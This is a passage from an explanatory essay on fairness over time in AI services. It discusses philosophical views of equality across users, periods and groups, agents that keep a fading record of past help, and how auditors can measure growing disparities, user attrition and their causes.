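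Saying that a user needs a lot of time is often another way of saying that they gain little per hour. If Ruth needs five hours to get the benefit Lena gets in one, it makes no difference which description the operator uses. But the help other users would lose doesn't affect what the charity owes Ruth. Broome counts that loss among the reasons that can outweigh fairness, so the operator might conclude that sending Ruth away is justified but still unfair to her. It would then have a reason to make up for the unfairness, perhaps by referring her to a human adviser.

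Payment can give someone a claim to a good. Robert Nozick objected to asking which distribution is best, because most goods already belong to somebody, and Parfit's examples deliberately leave such entitlements out. If Lena has bought six of the ten hours, only four are left to divide. But her payment doesn't reduce Ruth's need, so it doesn't determine who should get the other four. It also doesn't show that the charity should have sold her the six. That depends on whether the money pays for extra capacity, and the same is true of paid priority on AI servers.

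In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe a form of payment that might track need better. They imagine personal AI assistants that bid against each other in a virtual currency. When two users want the same hotel room, one assistant gives way and receives compensation, which it can spend on a request that matters more to its user. If everyone started with the same budget, bids would reflect urgency more than wealth. But the researchers cite evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals, so users with the same budget could still get unequal results.

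### Individuals or groups

The claims Broome describes belong to individuals, as do the benefits in Harsanyi's theorem and in most of Parfit's discussion. Rawls instead compared typical members of different classes of people, because institutions such as a tax system affect whole classes.

Applying a rule to group averages can reverse its effect. Suppose Ruth and Lena belong to one group, with an average of 30, and Omar is alone in another, at 24. Omar's group is worse off, so applying maximin to the groups gives him about 4.8 hours, which raises his level to 43. The remaining 5.2 hours or so go to Lena, because helping her raises her group's average fastest, and that average also reaches 43. The groups are now equal, but Ruth, the worst-off person, gets nothing. Smaller groups would reveal the problem in this case, but the average of any group with more than one member can hide it.

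Groups still matter for finding unfairness. When one person gets a poor answer in Spanish, neither that person nor the operator can tell whether the language or bad luck caused it. Only averages over many users show that the chatbot leaves out deadlines more often in Spanish. On an individualist view, that gap is evidence that the service treats people with equal claims differently, and the remedy is to fix the Spanish answers.

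Some people think groups have claims of their own, for example because of past discrimination against their members. A designer who accepts this may want parity between groups even when nobody can trace a current gap to unequal treatment. Someone who thinks only individuals have claims can support many of the same policies, since past discrimination often leaves people worse off today. The two views differ when extra help for a disadvantaged group goes to its well-off members but not to badly off members of an advantaged group, which an individualist would count as an error.

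## The period over which shares should be fair

Suppose an agent can help only one of two users each week, and it helps A for five weeks and then B for five. Their totals over the ten weeks are equal, but in every week one of them got nothing. If each week counts half as much as the week after it, with week ten counting as 1, A's weighted total is about 0.06 and B's is about 1.94, so A looks neglected.

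The rules for dividing benefits don't settle which of these comparisons matters. Cockburn (2025), in *The Rhythm of Justice*, imagines two cities that both aim for equality. One gives every citizen $100,000 at age 78. The other pays everyone 30 cents an hour and adjusts taxes continuously, so that nobody can spend more than twice as much as anybody else. Both would be absurd places to live, and Cockburn argues that a principle such as equality is indeterminate until someone specifies how to apply it over time.

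### Whole lives, moments and stages

Most egalitarian philosophers compare people's whole lives. Dennis McKerlie questioned this in *Equality and Time* (1989), and Larry Temkin took up the problem in *Inequality* (1993). *Equality of when?* (Galanis and Veneziani, 2017) compares the three main positions in the debate that followed.

Complete-life equality compares the totals people receive from birth to death. If we compare A's and B's totals over their time with the agent in the same way, they are equal. The main objection is that this view allows unequal treatment, however severe, if people later change places. Kappel (1997), in *Equality, Priority, and Time*, quotes Temkin's example of Job1, who is healthy, rich and loved, and Job2, a sick beggar who has lost his family. After forty years their fortunes reverse. Their lives are equally good overall, so complete-life equality implies that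 nothing is wrong at any point.

Bidadanure (2016), in *Making sense of age-group justice*, argues that the problem in such cases is often the relationship between people. If two castes take turns ruling each other for 20 years, the second period of domination doesn't cancel the first. This explanation is compatible with complete-life equality as an account of fair shares. Under it, A and B have little to complain about if they never meet, but more if they are colleagues and the agent's help puts one in charge of the other.

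Momentary equality compares people at the same time, so by this standard the agent is unfair in all ten weeks. The overall verdict depends on whether these gaps add up or cancel out. If they cancel, A's five weeks ahead offset B's five, and the verdict is the same as under complete-life equality. McKerlie thought they add up, which gives a total of ten. But the total would also be ten if A had received all the help for ten weeks, so taking turns would be no better than neglecting B throughout, which is hard to accept.

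Bidadanure adds that any choice of how long a "moment" lasts seems arbitrary. When people take turns, as with the daily doughnut, whether any inequality appears depends on that choice. When an agent can help only one person at a time, it can achieve perfect equality at every moment only by helping nobody.

Stage-by-stage equality compares the same stage of different people's lives, such as one person's old age with another's, even if those stages occur decades apart. For an AI service, the stages might be a user's first month and the months after it. Two users who join a year apart are then treated equally if each gets four hours of help in their first month and one hour in every later month.

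McKerlie's example of a city where the young live in comfort and the old in misery counts against this view. Everyone passes through both stages, so there is no inequality on this view, but the arrangement still seems wrong. Galanis and Veneziani reply that the old have no complaint about equality if they had the same comfortable youth. A more even life might be better for other reasons, such as prudence or making sure everyone always has enough. They defend stage-by-stage equality as the goal because it gives everyone the same sequence of benefits, and therefore the same total.

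They separate that goal from the question of what people are owed for past inequality. The distinction matters when a service improves over time. Early users had a worse first month than newcomers do, and since that can't be changed, the service could equalise first months only by making newcomers' just as bad. Stage-by-stage equality is therefore more useful for planning a service than for compensating users for past inequality.

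Kappel suggests that the objections to complete-life equality really express a concern for people who are badly off. In *Priority and Time*, McKerlie (1997) distinguishes priority for those whose whole lives go badly from priority for those who are badly off at a particular time. Under the second kind, an agent would save its resources to relieve one person's severe pain next month instead of another's milder pain today.

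### Why the agent needs a memory

An agent that sees only the present can't deliberately correct past imbalances. If every week looks the same to it, it must follow the same rule every week: always help A, always help B, or choose at random with fixed odds. If it tosses a fair coin each week for ten weeks, the chance that it helps each user exactly five times is only about one in four.

*Remembering to Be Fair* therefore gives the agent a record of the past. An agent that takes turns needs to remember only who got help last. If users come and go, or gain different amounts, it needs a fuller record.

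The designer also has to decide when to check fairness. The paper allows for checks at the end, at regular intervals, at every step, or after some event, such as handing out a dozen doughnuts. It illustrates the difference with 80,000 vaccine doses for two countries, delivered over four months. One plan sends 20,000 a month to the first country for two months and then to the second. The other sends each country 10,000 a month. Suppose the monthly score is the number of doses that the worse-served country has received so far:

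| Plan | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One country, then the other | 0 | 0 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 15,000 |
| Both countries every month | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 25,000 |

Checking only at the end gives the plans the same result. The monthly scores use totals to date, unlike momentary equality, so later deliveries can close a gap. The wait still lowers the average score.

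The same paper suggests a way to record who waited. At each step, the method subtracts the average total from each user's total, then adds up the results over time. In the opening example, B is behind for nine weeks and ends with −12.5, while A ends with +12.5. If B goes first in the next ten weeks, both return to zero, so taking turns to go first shares the waiting as well as the help.

Adding a record gives the agent many more situations to learn about. The paper's algorithm, FairQCM, speeds up learning by reusing each experience. After the agent gives someone a doughnut, FairQCM also works out what the result would have been if the earlier totals had been different, and learns from those imagined cases. In a simulated shop with five customers who were not always at the counter, FairQCM achieved higher Nash welfare than other learning agents with memory.

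### Letting the past fade

In a service with no end date, a running total can grow without limit. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) shows why this makes learning difficult. Suppose each user can gain up to one unit a week and the record is kept in whole units. After 100 weeks, the record needs about 100 levels for each user, or 100¹⁰ combinations for ten users. After 1,000 weeks, it needs about 1,000¹⁰ combinations, so the agent keeps reaching totals it has never encountered.

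They propose a record that fades:

Zₜ = d × Zₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Here uₜ is the user's benefit in week t, Z is the record, and d is a number from 0 to 1. Setting d to 0 ignores the past, and setting it to 1 keeps a full record. The opening example used 0.5. If d is below 1 and nobody can gain more than one unit a week, the record never exceeds 1/(1 − d), which is 10 when d is 0.9. The number of levels then stops growing with time, although the number of combinations still multiplies with each extra user.

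| d | Weeks until a benefit counts half | Roughly equivalent to remembering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3.1 | 5 weeks |
| 0.90 | 6.6 | 10 weeks |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 20 weeks |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 weeks |

Kumar and Yeoh tested this in a simulation where ten users competed for two items at each step. Two users always gained between 0.8 and 1 from an item, while the others gained a random amount between 0 and 1. The reward gave 90% of the weight to improvements in fairness and 10% to total benefit. Runs lasted from 100 to 10,000 steps.

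Without memory, the agent produced high inequality. With a full record, it did well in runs of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it was no fairer than the agent without memory. Agents with a suitable fading record kept inequality low even in the longest runs. A fading factor of 0.9 was enough for Nash welfare, but maximin needed 0.99 because its score changes less often, which gives the agent less to learn from.

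These results show that a full record can make learning harder, but not that it is unusable. Every agent trained for a million steps, so those in the longest runs saw only 100 complete runs. A scheduler such as VTC can keep a running count for each customer without this difficulty because it follows a fixed rule instead of learning one. *Remembering to Be Fair* also tests a record of how far each user is ahead of the worst-off one. Those numbers stay small if the agent keeps users close together, and they are enough to choose whom to help under maximin. Kumar and Yeoh did not include this kind of record in their comparison.

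They also cite research showing that people care less about distant events and forgive old wrongs more easily. These findings may help predict how users will react, but someone who no longer minds a wrong may still be owed something for it.

### Newcomers

In one of Kumar and Yeoh's examples, Alice is the only user for ten steps, and then Bob joins. Suppose each step is a week with one unit of help, and the agent always helps whoever has the lower record. The type of record determines how long Alice has to wait:

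| Record | Weeks of help Bob gets before Alice's next turn |
|---|---|
| Full | 10 |
| Fading, d = 0.9 | 5 |
| Last four weeks only | 2 |
| Fading, d = 0.5 | 1 |
| Starts when Bob joins | 0 or 1 |

Alice can fairly object to waiting ten weeks, since the help she received before Bob joined took nothing from him. Momentary equality supports her, because it requires only equal shares from the day he arrives. Complete-life equality, applied to totals from the service, favours giving Bob extra help now, though he may also catch up by staying after Alice leaves. Stage-by-stage equality has the strangest result, because Bob should get all the help in his first ten weeks, as Alice did, and the next newcomer should then displace him. If two people join together, the agent can't give all its help to both.

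Suppose instead that Bob had been there from the start, asking for help and getting none. The totals would still be ten and zero, but it would now be reasonable to give him ten weeks to catch up. The fading record with d = 0.5 would cancel his claim after one week. An agent therefore needs to know when each user joined as well as what they received. Starting the count at arrival is defensible for someone who came later, but less so for someone the operator kept out, for example by not supporting their language.

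### Users who stayed away

B may have had no help in the first five weeks because B didn't want any. If both users had the same options and chose different weeks, the result is hard to call unequal treatment. In *Social Injustice*, Wagland explains that many egalitarians judge equality over complete lives for this reason. An equal share over a lifetime lets people decide when to use it and makes them responsible for the result. If everyone got a fresh share each period, some could squander theirs and claim again, leaving less for those who had been careful.

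This argument supports keeping a full record when users can save their shares. Someone who leaves this month's credits unspent shouldn't lose them because another user has run out. But unused chip time can't be saved, so repaying a user who was absent in March means taking April's time from other people. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin's test for equality, which Wagland describes, compares everything in people's lives over time, including their occupations. By that test, someone who spent March on holiday can't complain about missing the agent's help without also counting the holiday.

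Users who left because the service was poor should be treated differently. Speakers whose accents a speech recogniser keeps getting wrong may look idle in its records, but they stopped using it because it served them unfairly. If the agent cancels their claims when they leave, it never has to make up for driving them away. Before treating inactivity as a choice, an operator could check how well the agent served those users before they stopped, or ask them why they left.

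### Harm that cannot be made up later

Equal totals do little for people whose help arrives too late. A country that gets its vaccines two months after another can't use them to prevent the illnesses of those two months. A call from ARMMAN after a baby's first birthday can't replace one during pregnancy. Under complete-life equality, the loss still counts and may require some other benefit in return, but nothing can compensate a patient who has died. Full and fading records have the same weakness because they show a shortfall only after it has happened.

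For such cases, the agent needs a minimum that applies at all times. Wagland notes that a social minimum, a level below which nobody should fall, always concerns how people are doing at a particular time. The agent could first meet every urgent need it can, then use a record to divide the rest.

Planning each person's help over time might not protect them when they are badly off. In *Justice and the Elderly*, McKerlie discusses the proposal to divide resources between age groups as a prudent person would divide them over a single life. He objects that a prudent person would set aside little for being very old and ill, because help at that stage is expensive and many people never reach it. McKerlie thinks the present suffering of people who do reach it is a separate reason to help them, though larger benefits for others can outweigh that reason.

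Some early advantages also grow. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes research on predictive policing in which sending more police to an area leads to more reported incidents there, and so to continued surveillance. A record that gives older decisions less weight would increasingly discount the first decision while its effects continued. In such cases the agent should consider people's present condition as well as past allocations, which requires a way to measure a widening gap.

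### Matching the record to the benefit

A fixed window is easy for users to check and suits benefits that expire when it ends, such as a monthly allowance. But the record is wiped at the end of each window. With five-week windows, the agent in the opening example could give A everything for five weeks and then do the same in the next window, because the earlier weeks would no longer count. A rolling window has no single reset date, but the agent has to store each week separately so that it knows what to drop.

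A full record is most defensible when the effects of help last. Kumar and Yeoh say it is especially relevant to long-term healthcare and education funding, where correcting old disparities matters. The record should cover only the time when a user was present and wanted help, or would have wanted it if the service had been better.

A fading record suits small, frequent benefits whose effects soon pass, such as short waits for a taxi. Designers should base its half-life on how long a missed turn matters to the person who missed it. The finding that maximin needed a longer memory than Nash welfare doesn't help designers choose a half-life, because it reflects how easily the agent learned.

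## Measuring disparities that build up over time

A record of past help lets an agent correct imbalances as it works. An outside auditor needs to find out how large the gaps between users are, whether they are growing, and whether the agent caused them. This requires choosing a benefit to measure and a way to compare users, following the same users long enough to see a trend, and then looking for the cause.

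### Choosing what to measure

Benefit is often hard to observe, so services use stand-ins such as clicks, viewing time or the number of messages sent. These can even be higher for users who benefit less. Someone with weak English who has to ask a chatbot the same thing twice sends more messages than a fluent writer who asks once, and so looks more engaged.

Recommenders usually infer what people like from clicks and purchases, as Rampisela explains in the doctoral thesis *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2025). Tests on old data usually count an item as irrelevant if the user never rated it, so a good suggestion can count as a mistake. If one group rates fewer of the items it likes, such a test may show a disparity that doesn't exist.

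A measure can also track the wrong people. Recommenders sometimes promote less popular items to be fair to the people who made them. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) found that users with short or unstable histories reached their limit for unfamiliar items sooner than users with long histories, so the same amount of novelty was worse for them. Counting how often each item appears doesn't measure this effect on users.

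Before relying on a stand-in for benefit, such as clicks, the auditor can ask a sample of users from each group whether they got what they needed. If 80 of every 100 clicks in group A led to something the user wanted, but only 50 in group B, equal numbers of clicks would hide a large difference in benefit.

### Choosing the comparison

Suppose an agent serves 100 users in group A and 100 in group B, and the auditor scores each user's benefit from 0 to 1. Everyone in A scores 0.8, while half of B score 0.8 and half score 0.4.

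The simplest comparison is the gap between the groups' averages, which is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The gap would be the same if the averages were 0.3 and 0.1, so the auditor should also report the worst-off group's average, here 0.6. The Gini coefficient compares individuals regardless of group.

The Theil index can do both. It compares people's shares of the total benefit with their shares of the population. *Energy Justice and Equity* (2023), a review of fairness in energy policy, gives the formula as

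T = q₁ ln(q₁/p₁) + q₂ ln(q₂/p₂) + … + qₙ ln(qₙ/pₙ)

where qᵢ is user i's share of the benefit and pᵢ is 1/n. The index is 0 when everyone has the same. It also splits exactly into two parts. For the part between groups, the auditor applies the same formula to the groups' shares. For the part within groups, the auditor computes each group's own index and weights it by the group's share of the benefit.

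In the example, group A has half the users and 57% of the benefit, which makes the between-group part of the inequality 0.0102. Everyone in A receives the same benefit, so A's index is 0. B's index is 0.0566, and B has 43% of the benefit, so the within-group part is 0.0243. About 70% of the inequality is therefore inside group B.

Now suppose a second service gives 0.8 to three quarters of each group and 0.4 to the rest.

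| Measure | First service | Second service |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between group averages | 0.2 | 0 |
| Worst group's average | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| Theil index | 0.0345 | 0.0345 |
| Part between groups | 0.0102 | 0 |
| Part within groups | 0.0243 | 0.0345 |

The second service has no gap between groups, yet just as many people are badly served. In *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018) studied a family of indices, including Theil's, that split inequality into a part between groups and a part within them. The Gini coefficient does not split this way. They showed that minimising only the between-group part can increase the within-group part by more, raising overall inequality.

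Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025), in *Stairway to Fairness*, found large differences of this kind when they used language models to recommend films, jobs and music. For one model's film recommendations, the Gini coefficient was 0.13 across 12 groups defined by gender, age and work, but 0.71 across individuals. Chance may explain part of the individual figure, since each person's score depended on a single list of ten recommendations, and averaging over a group removes much of that noise.

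### Testing the measure itself

An auditor should test a measure on invented cases before using it on real ones. Rampisela's thesis describes some measures that are undefined in certain situations and others that have no stated maximum, so it's unclear whether a score of 50 is good or bad. Other measures use only a small part of their scale. For the same set of systems, scores ranged from 0 to 0.04 on one measure and from 0.6 to 1 on another, although both scales run from 0 (fairest) to 1.

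In *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026) ran a test that any auditor could repeat. They gave every user relevant recommendations, then switched 10% of users at a time to irrelevant ones until nobody had relevant ones. They expected unfairness to peak when half the users were served well and half badly, and to vanish at the end. Of the existing measures, only the standard deviation followed this pattern. The Gini coefficient kept rising as quality fell and was undefined at the end, because it divides by the average. Two other measures hardly changed.

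Some researchers consider it undesirable that the Gini coefficient can rise as fewer users benefit, but this follows from its definition. When half the users score 1 and the rest score 0, the coefficient is 0.5. When only a tenth score 1, it is 0.9, and many people would agree that the second distribution is more unequal. The standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.3 over the same change. An auditor who sees the coefficient rise should therefore check whether the best-served users pulled ahead or everyone's benefit fell.

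The same study proposes a new measure, PUF, which averages the difference in benefit over all pairs of users and gives more weight to pairs with similar histories. PUF also passed the test, needed much less computation than most of the other measures, and ranked the recommenders in a different order from every existing measure. But relying on similar histories is risky in a long audit. Someone the agent has served badly for a year may have clicked on little and so resemble nobody, and PUF would then give the gap hardly any weight. On one video data set, where most users had little in common, PUF never exceeded 0.0003 for any recommender, while the standard deviation of the main quality score ranged from 0.05 to 0.12.

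Measures that combine fairness and quality in one number also have problems. In October 2026, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues studied measures of fairness to items rather than users in *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance*. For six data sets, they worked out the best combinations of fairness and relevance that any recommender could reach, then measured how far each real recommender fell short. Existing measures did not reliably indicate that distance. The distance is the researchers' own standard, and it depends on how much weight the auditor gives to each aim. Reporting fairness and quality separately, as the thesis suggests, avoids choosing that weight.

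### Following the gap over time

A snapshot shows only the current gap. The accumulated gap is the sum of the gaps in every period so far, and the rate of change shows whether the gap is growing or shrinking. The table describes three services after six months.

| Service | Gap in months 1 to 6 | Current gap | Accumulated gap | Change per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing | 0.35, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.35 | −0.05 |
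| Steady | 0.10 throughout | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Opening | 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | +0.02 |

A snapshot in month six shows the three as equal. So far, the first has done the most harm and the third the least. If these trends continue, the first's gap will be gone by month eight, and the third will have the largest accumulated gap by month 13.

*Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* (Yin, Raab and colleagues, 2023) calls the gap at one step "disparity" and the accumulated amount "distortion". Its main example squares each gap, so a month with A ahead and a month with B ahead both increase the total. If the auditor keeps the signs instead, the two months offset each other. People who disagree about the ethics of taking turns disagree about whether they should, so an auditor would do well to publish both totals.

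Adding up monthly success rates can also hide a gap when demand varies. Suppose the agent is short of capacity in January and meets only 20% of each group's requests, then meets 80% in February. Group A makes 100 requests in January and 10 in February, while group B makes 10 and then 100. The groups' success rates are equal in each month, but over the two months the agent meets 28 of A's 110 requests and 82 of B's. The long-term benefit rate, described by Gohar and colleagues, avoids this problem by dividing all the help a group has received by all the help it needed. It can't show whether the operator could have provided more capacity in January.

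The auditor should track people's circumstances as well as the agent's decisions. Yin and colleagues warn that pursuing short-term fairness can widen the underlying differences, which then require ever larger corrections. For example, loan approval rates can stay equal while defaults lower one group's credit scores. The auditor should also keep measuring after a gap is repaired, because the feedback that produced it is still operating and, as De Pasquale and colleagues point out, can bring it back.

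### Users who leave

In the example with two groups, suppose the 50 users in B who score 0.4 give up after the first month. Everyone who remains scores 0.8, so the gap among current users falls from 0.2 to 0, and the service appears fair only because the people it served worst have left.

To avoid this mistake, the auditor lists everyone who was using the service at the start and keeps all of them in the calculation. People who join later form separate lists by starting date, since newcomers could otherwise replace those who left and hide the loss. The auditor then has to assume something about the 50 who are gone:

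| Assumption about those who left | B's average | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.8 | 0 |
| They still score 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| They score 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| They score 0.7 with a rival service | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| They score 1 elsewhere | 0.9 | −0.1 |

The right assumption depends on what the auditor wants to measure. If it is what people gain from this agent, someone who still needs help but no longer uses the agent gains 0. The accumulated gap after six months is then 0.2 + 5 × 0.4 = 2.2, compared with 0.2 if the auditor counts only current users. If it is how well off people are, those who found a good alternative have lost little. A woman who leaves a maternal health programme because her child has turned one no longer needs the service, so her record should end when she leaves instead of continuing with scores of 0.

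When nobody knows what happened to the people who left, the auditor can report the whole range of possible values, here from −0.1 to 0.4. The range is wide because half of B is missing. If only five people had left, the range would be 0.05 wide. Tracing and interviewing even some of the leavers can narrow the range, provided that those who respond are like those who don't.

Interviews can also reveal why people left. Zhang and colleagues note that people may leave because a service makes mistakes or because it treats members of their own group unequally, for example by giving awards to unqualified applicants but not qualified ones. A comparison of group averages would miss the second reason.

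Records of users who leave can also provide evidence of disparities. *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026), a 28-day study of personalised AI encouragement, checked whether the share who left differed between groups, whether one group left sooner, and whether leavers had differed from the others at the start. Its groups were very small. In one cohort, three of nine people dropped out of the control group and four of nine dropped out of a group that received videos. With so few people, a test that finds no significant difference is weak evidence that there isn't one.

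### Small groups and repeated tests

Small groups make averages unreliable. For the film recommendations in *Stairway to Fairness*, the median group had 31 users and the smallest had two. Individual scores averaged 0.23 with a standard deviation of 0.33. The usual 95% margin of error for a group's average is

1.96 × standard deviation / √(number of users)

which is about ±0.12 for 31 users, or half the average itself. The best- and worst-served groups differed by 0.19, so chance could explain much of the difference. To measure a gap between two groups to within 0.05, an auditor would need about 335 users in each.

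Following the same people for longer gives more data, but 12 monthly scores from one person carry less information than single scores from 12 people, because someone who is badly served in March will probably be badly served in April too. The auditor should therefore average each person's scores first and calculate the margin of error from the number of people.

Frequent checks raise the chance of a false alarm. An auditor who tests one gap every month at the usual 5% threshold has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the months are independent and there is no real gap. Testing 12 groups every month means 144 tests a year, and about seven would appear significant by chance. The auditor can choose one main comparison and a few test dates in advance, and treat any other apparent gap as a lead to check on new data. A stricter threshold also reduces false alarms, but it makes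 real gaps in small groups even harder to detect.

### Missing demographic data and privacy

Many services don't record race, disability or first language, and Gohar and colleagues note that privacy laws limit access to such data. Inequality between individuals can still be measured without it. Of the eight systems compared in *Stairway to Fairness*, the one with the lowest Gini coefficient across individuals always had the lowest across groups too. But the full rankings on the two measures often differed, so a measure for individuals can't replace a comparison of groups. It also can't identify who is badly served.

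An outside auditor could recruit volunteers who state their own group, but volunteers may be unlike the service's real users. *P2NIA* (2025), a study of privacy-preserving audits, shows that testing a model on a different population gives wrong estimates of fairness. Suppose the gap is 0.3 among new users and zero among long-standing ones. If new users make up half the volunteers but a tenth of the service's users, the audit's estimate will be 0.15 when the true figure is 0.03. If the company publishes the share of its users who are new, the auditor can correct for this by reweighting the volunteers.

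Publishing detailed results can reveal private information. The job data in *Stairway to Fairness* had a subgroup with one member, so its average would be that person's score. Leaving out groups below a minimum size protects their members, but then outsiders can't check how the agent treats them. The auditor could combine several months' newcomers until the group is large enough to report, or interview the few members with their consent.

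### Gaps the agent caused and gaps it inherited

Groups may differ before they use an agent, so a gap alone doesn't show that the agent is at fault. A randomized trial is the most convincing way to find out. Within each group, the auditor assigns some users to the agent and others to the previous service. If the gap after six months is 0.20 with the agent and 0.15 without it, the agent has added about 0.05. Estimating this difference between two gaps takes about four times as many users as estimating one gap with the same precision. If everyone competes for the same calls or chips, helping users in one half of the trial affects users in the other, so the auditor has to assign whole clinics or servers instead of individuals.

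When a trial is impossible, paired tests can isolate the effect of a stated trait, as in the audits that changed only a user's caste or name. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) extends this method from single requests to accounts that run for days. The researchers created simulated users with fixed patterns of behaviour and randomly varied their location, age and gender. Platforms sometimes ban such accounts, which would bias the comparison if they banned one kind more often. The researchers checked how long each of the 826 accounts stayed active and found no evidence that this differed between groups.

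Paired tests vary one trait and hold everything else constant, so they miss gaps that arise from other differences between groups. Suppose a chatbot gives less detailed answers to anyone with weak English. It would pass a test in which two users write equally well and differ only in nationality, but it would still serve many immigrants worse.

In a simulation, the auditor can start two groups in identical circumstances, so any gap that appears can't have come from where they started. The auditor can also run the same simulated people under several policies, count everyone who leaves the service, and cover years of use in minutes. The conclusions depend on the simulation's assumptions about how people react. One way to test these assumptions is to fit the simulation to a service's first six months of data and check whether it predicts the next six, including who leaves.

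Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *What Hides behind Unfairness?*, offer a way to separate the causes using recorded data. They define the gap as the difference in future return that a change of group would make, and trace it to three sources: the different situations in which the groups start, the agent's decisions, and the environment, meaning whatever determines what people gain from a decision and what happens to them next. To measure the environment's direct effect on benefit R, the auditor compares members of the two groups who were in the same situation s and received the same action a:

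direct effect = the sum over all s and a of (E[R | A, s, a] − E[R | B, s, a]) × P(s, a | B)

E is the average benefit, and P is how often members of B are in that situation and receive that action. Replacing R with the next situation in the same formula shows whether the environment moves the groups along different paths.

Suppose an agent gives the same help to all users in two groups, A and B. In group A, 80% are experienced and gain 0.9, while 20% are new and gain 0.5. In group B, half are experienced and gain 0.8, and half are new and gain 0.4. The average gains are 0.82 and 0.60, a gap of 0.22. At each experience level, members of B gain 0.10 less than members of A, so the direct effect of group membership is 0.10. The other 0.12 arises because B has a larger share of new users.

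If the environment gives one group less for the same treatment, treating both groups alike will preserve the gap, and an operator who wants equal returns has to give the disadvantaged group extra help. If it doesn't, Deng and colleagues argue, the agent should keep differences in treatment as small as possible. They tested the formulas in a simulation where an agent sends resources to deal with incidents such as rat infestations in two communities. The estimates were close to zero when the simulation treated the communities alike and grew as the researchers gave one community a larger advantage. An agent that planned with this information narrowed the gap considerably but performed slightly worse.

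Real records are less complete. If the description of a user's situation leaves out savings, an effect of wealth will look like an effect of group membership. If no member of A ever received some action that members of B did, the formula has no data from A to compare with B's for that action.

Deng and colleagues also measure inherited inequality by the groups' current situations, which works only if the audit begins when the agent does. In the example, B may have more new users because its experienced users gave up on the agent last year. An auditor who starts later would count that difference as inherited, although the agent caused it. Operators should record each group's situation before they switch an agent on.
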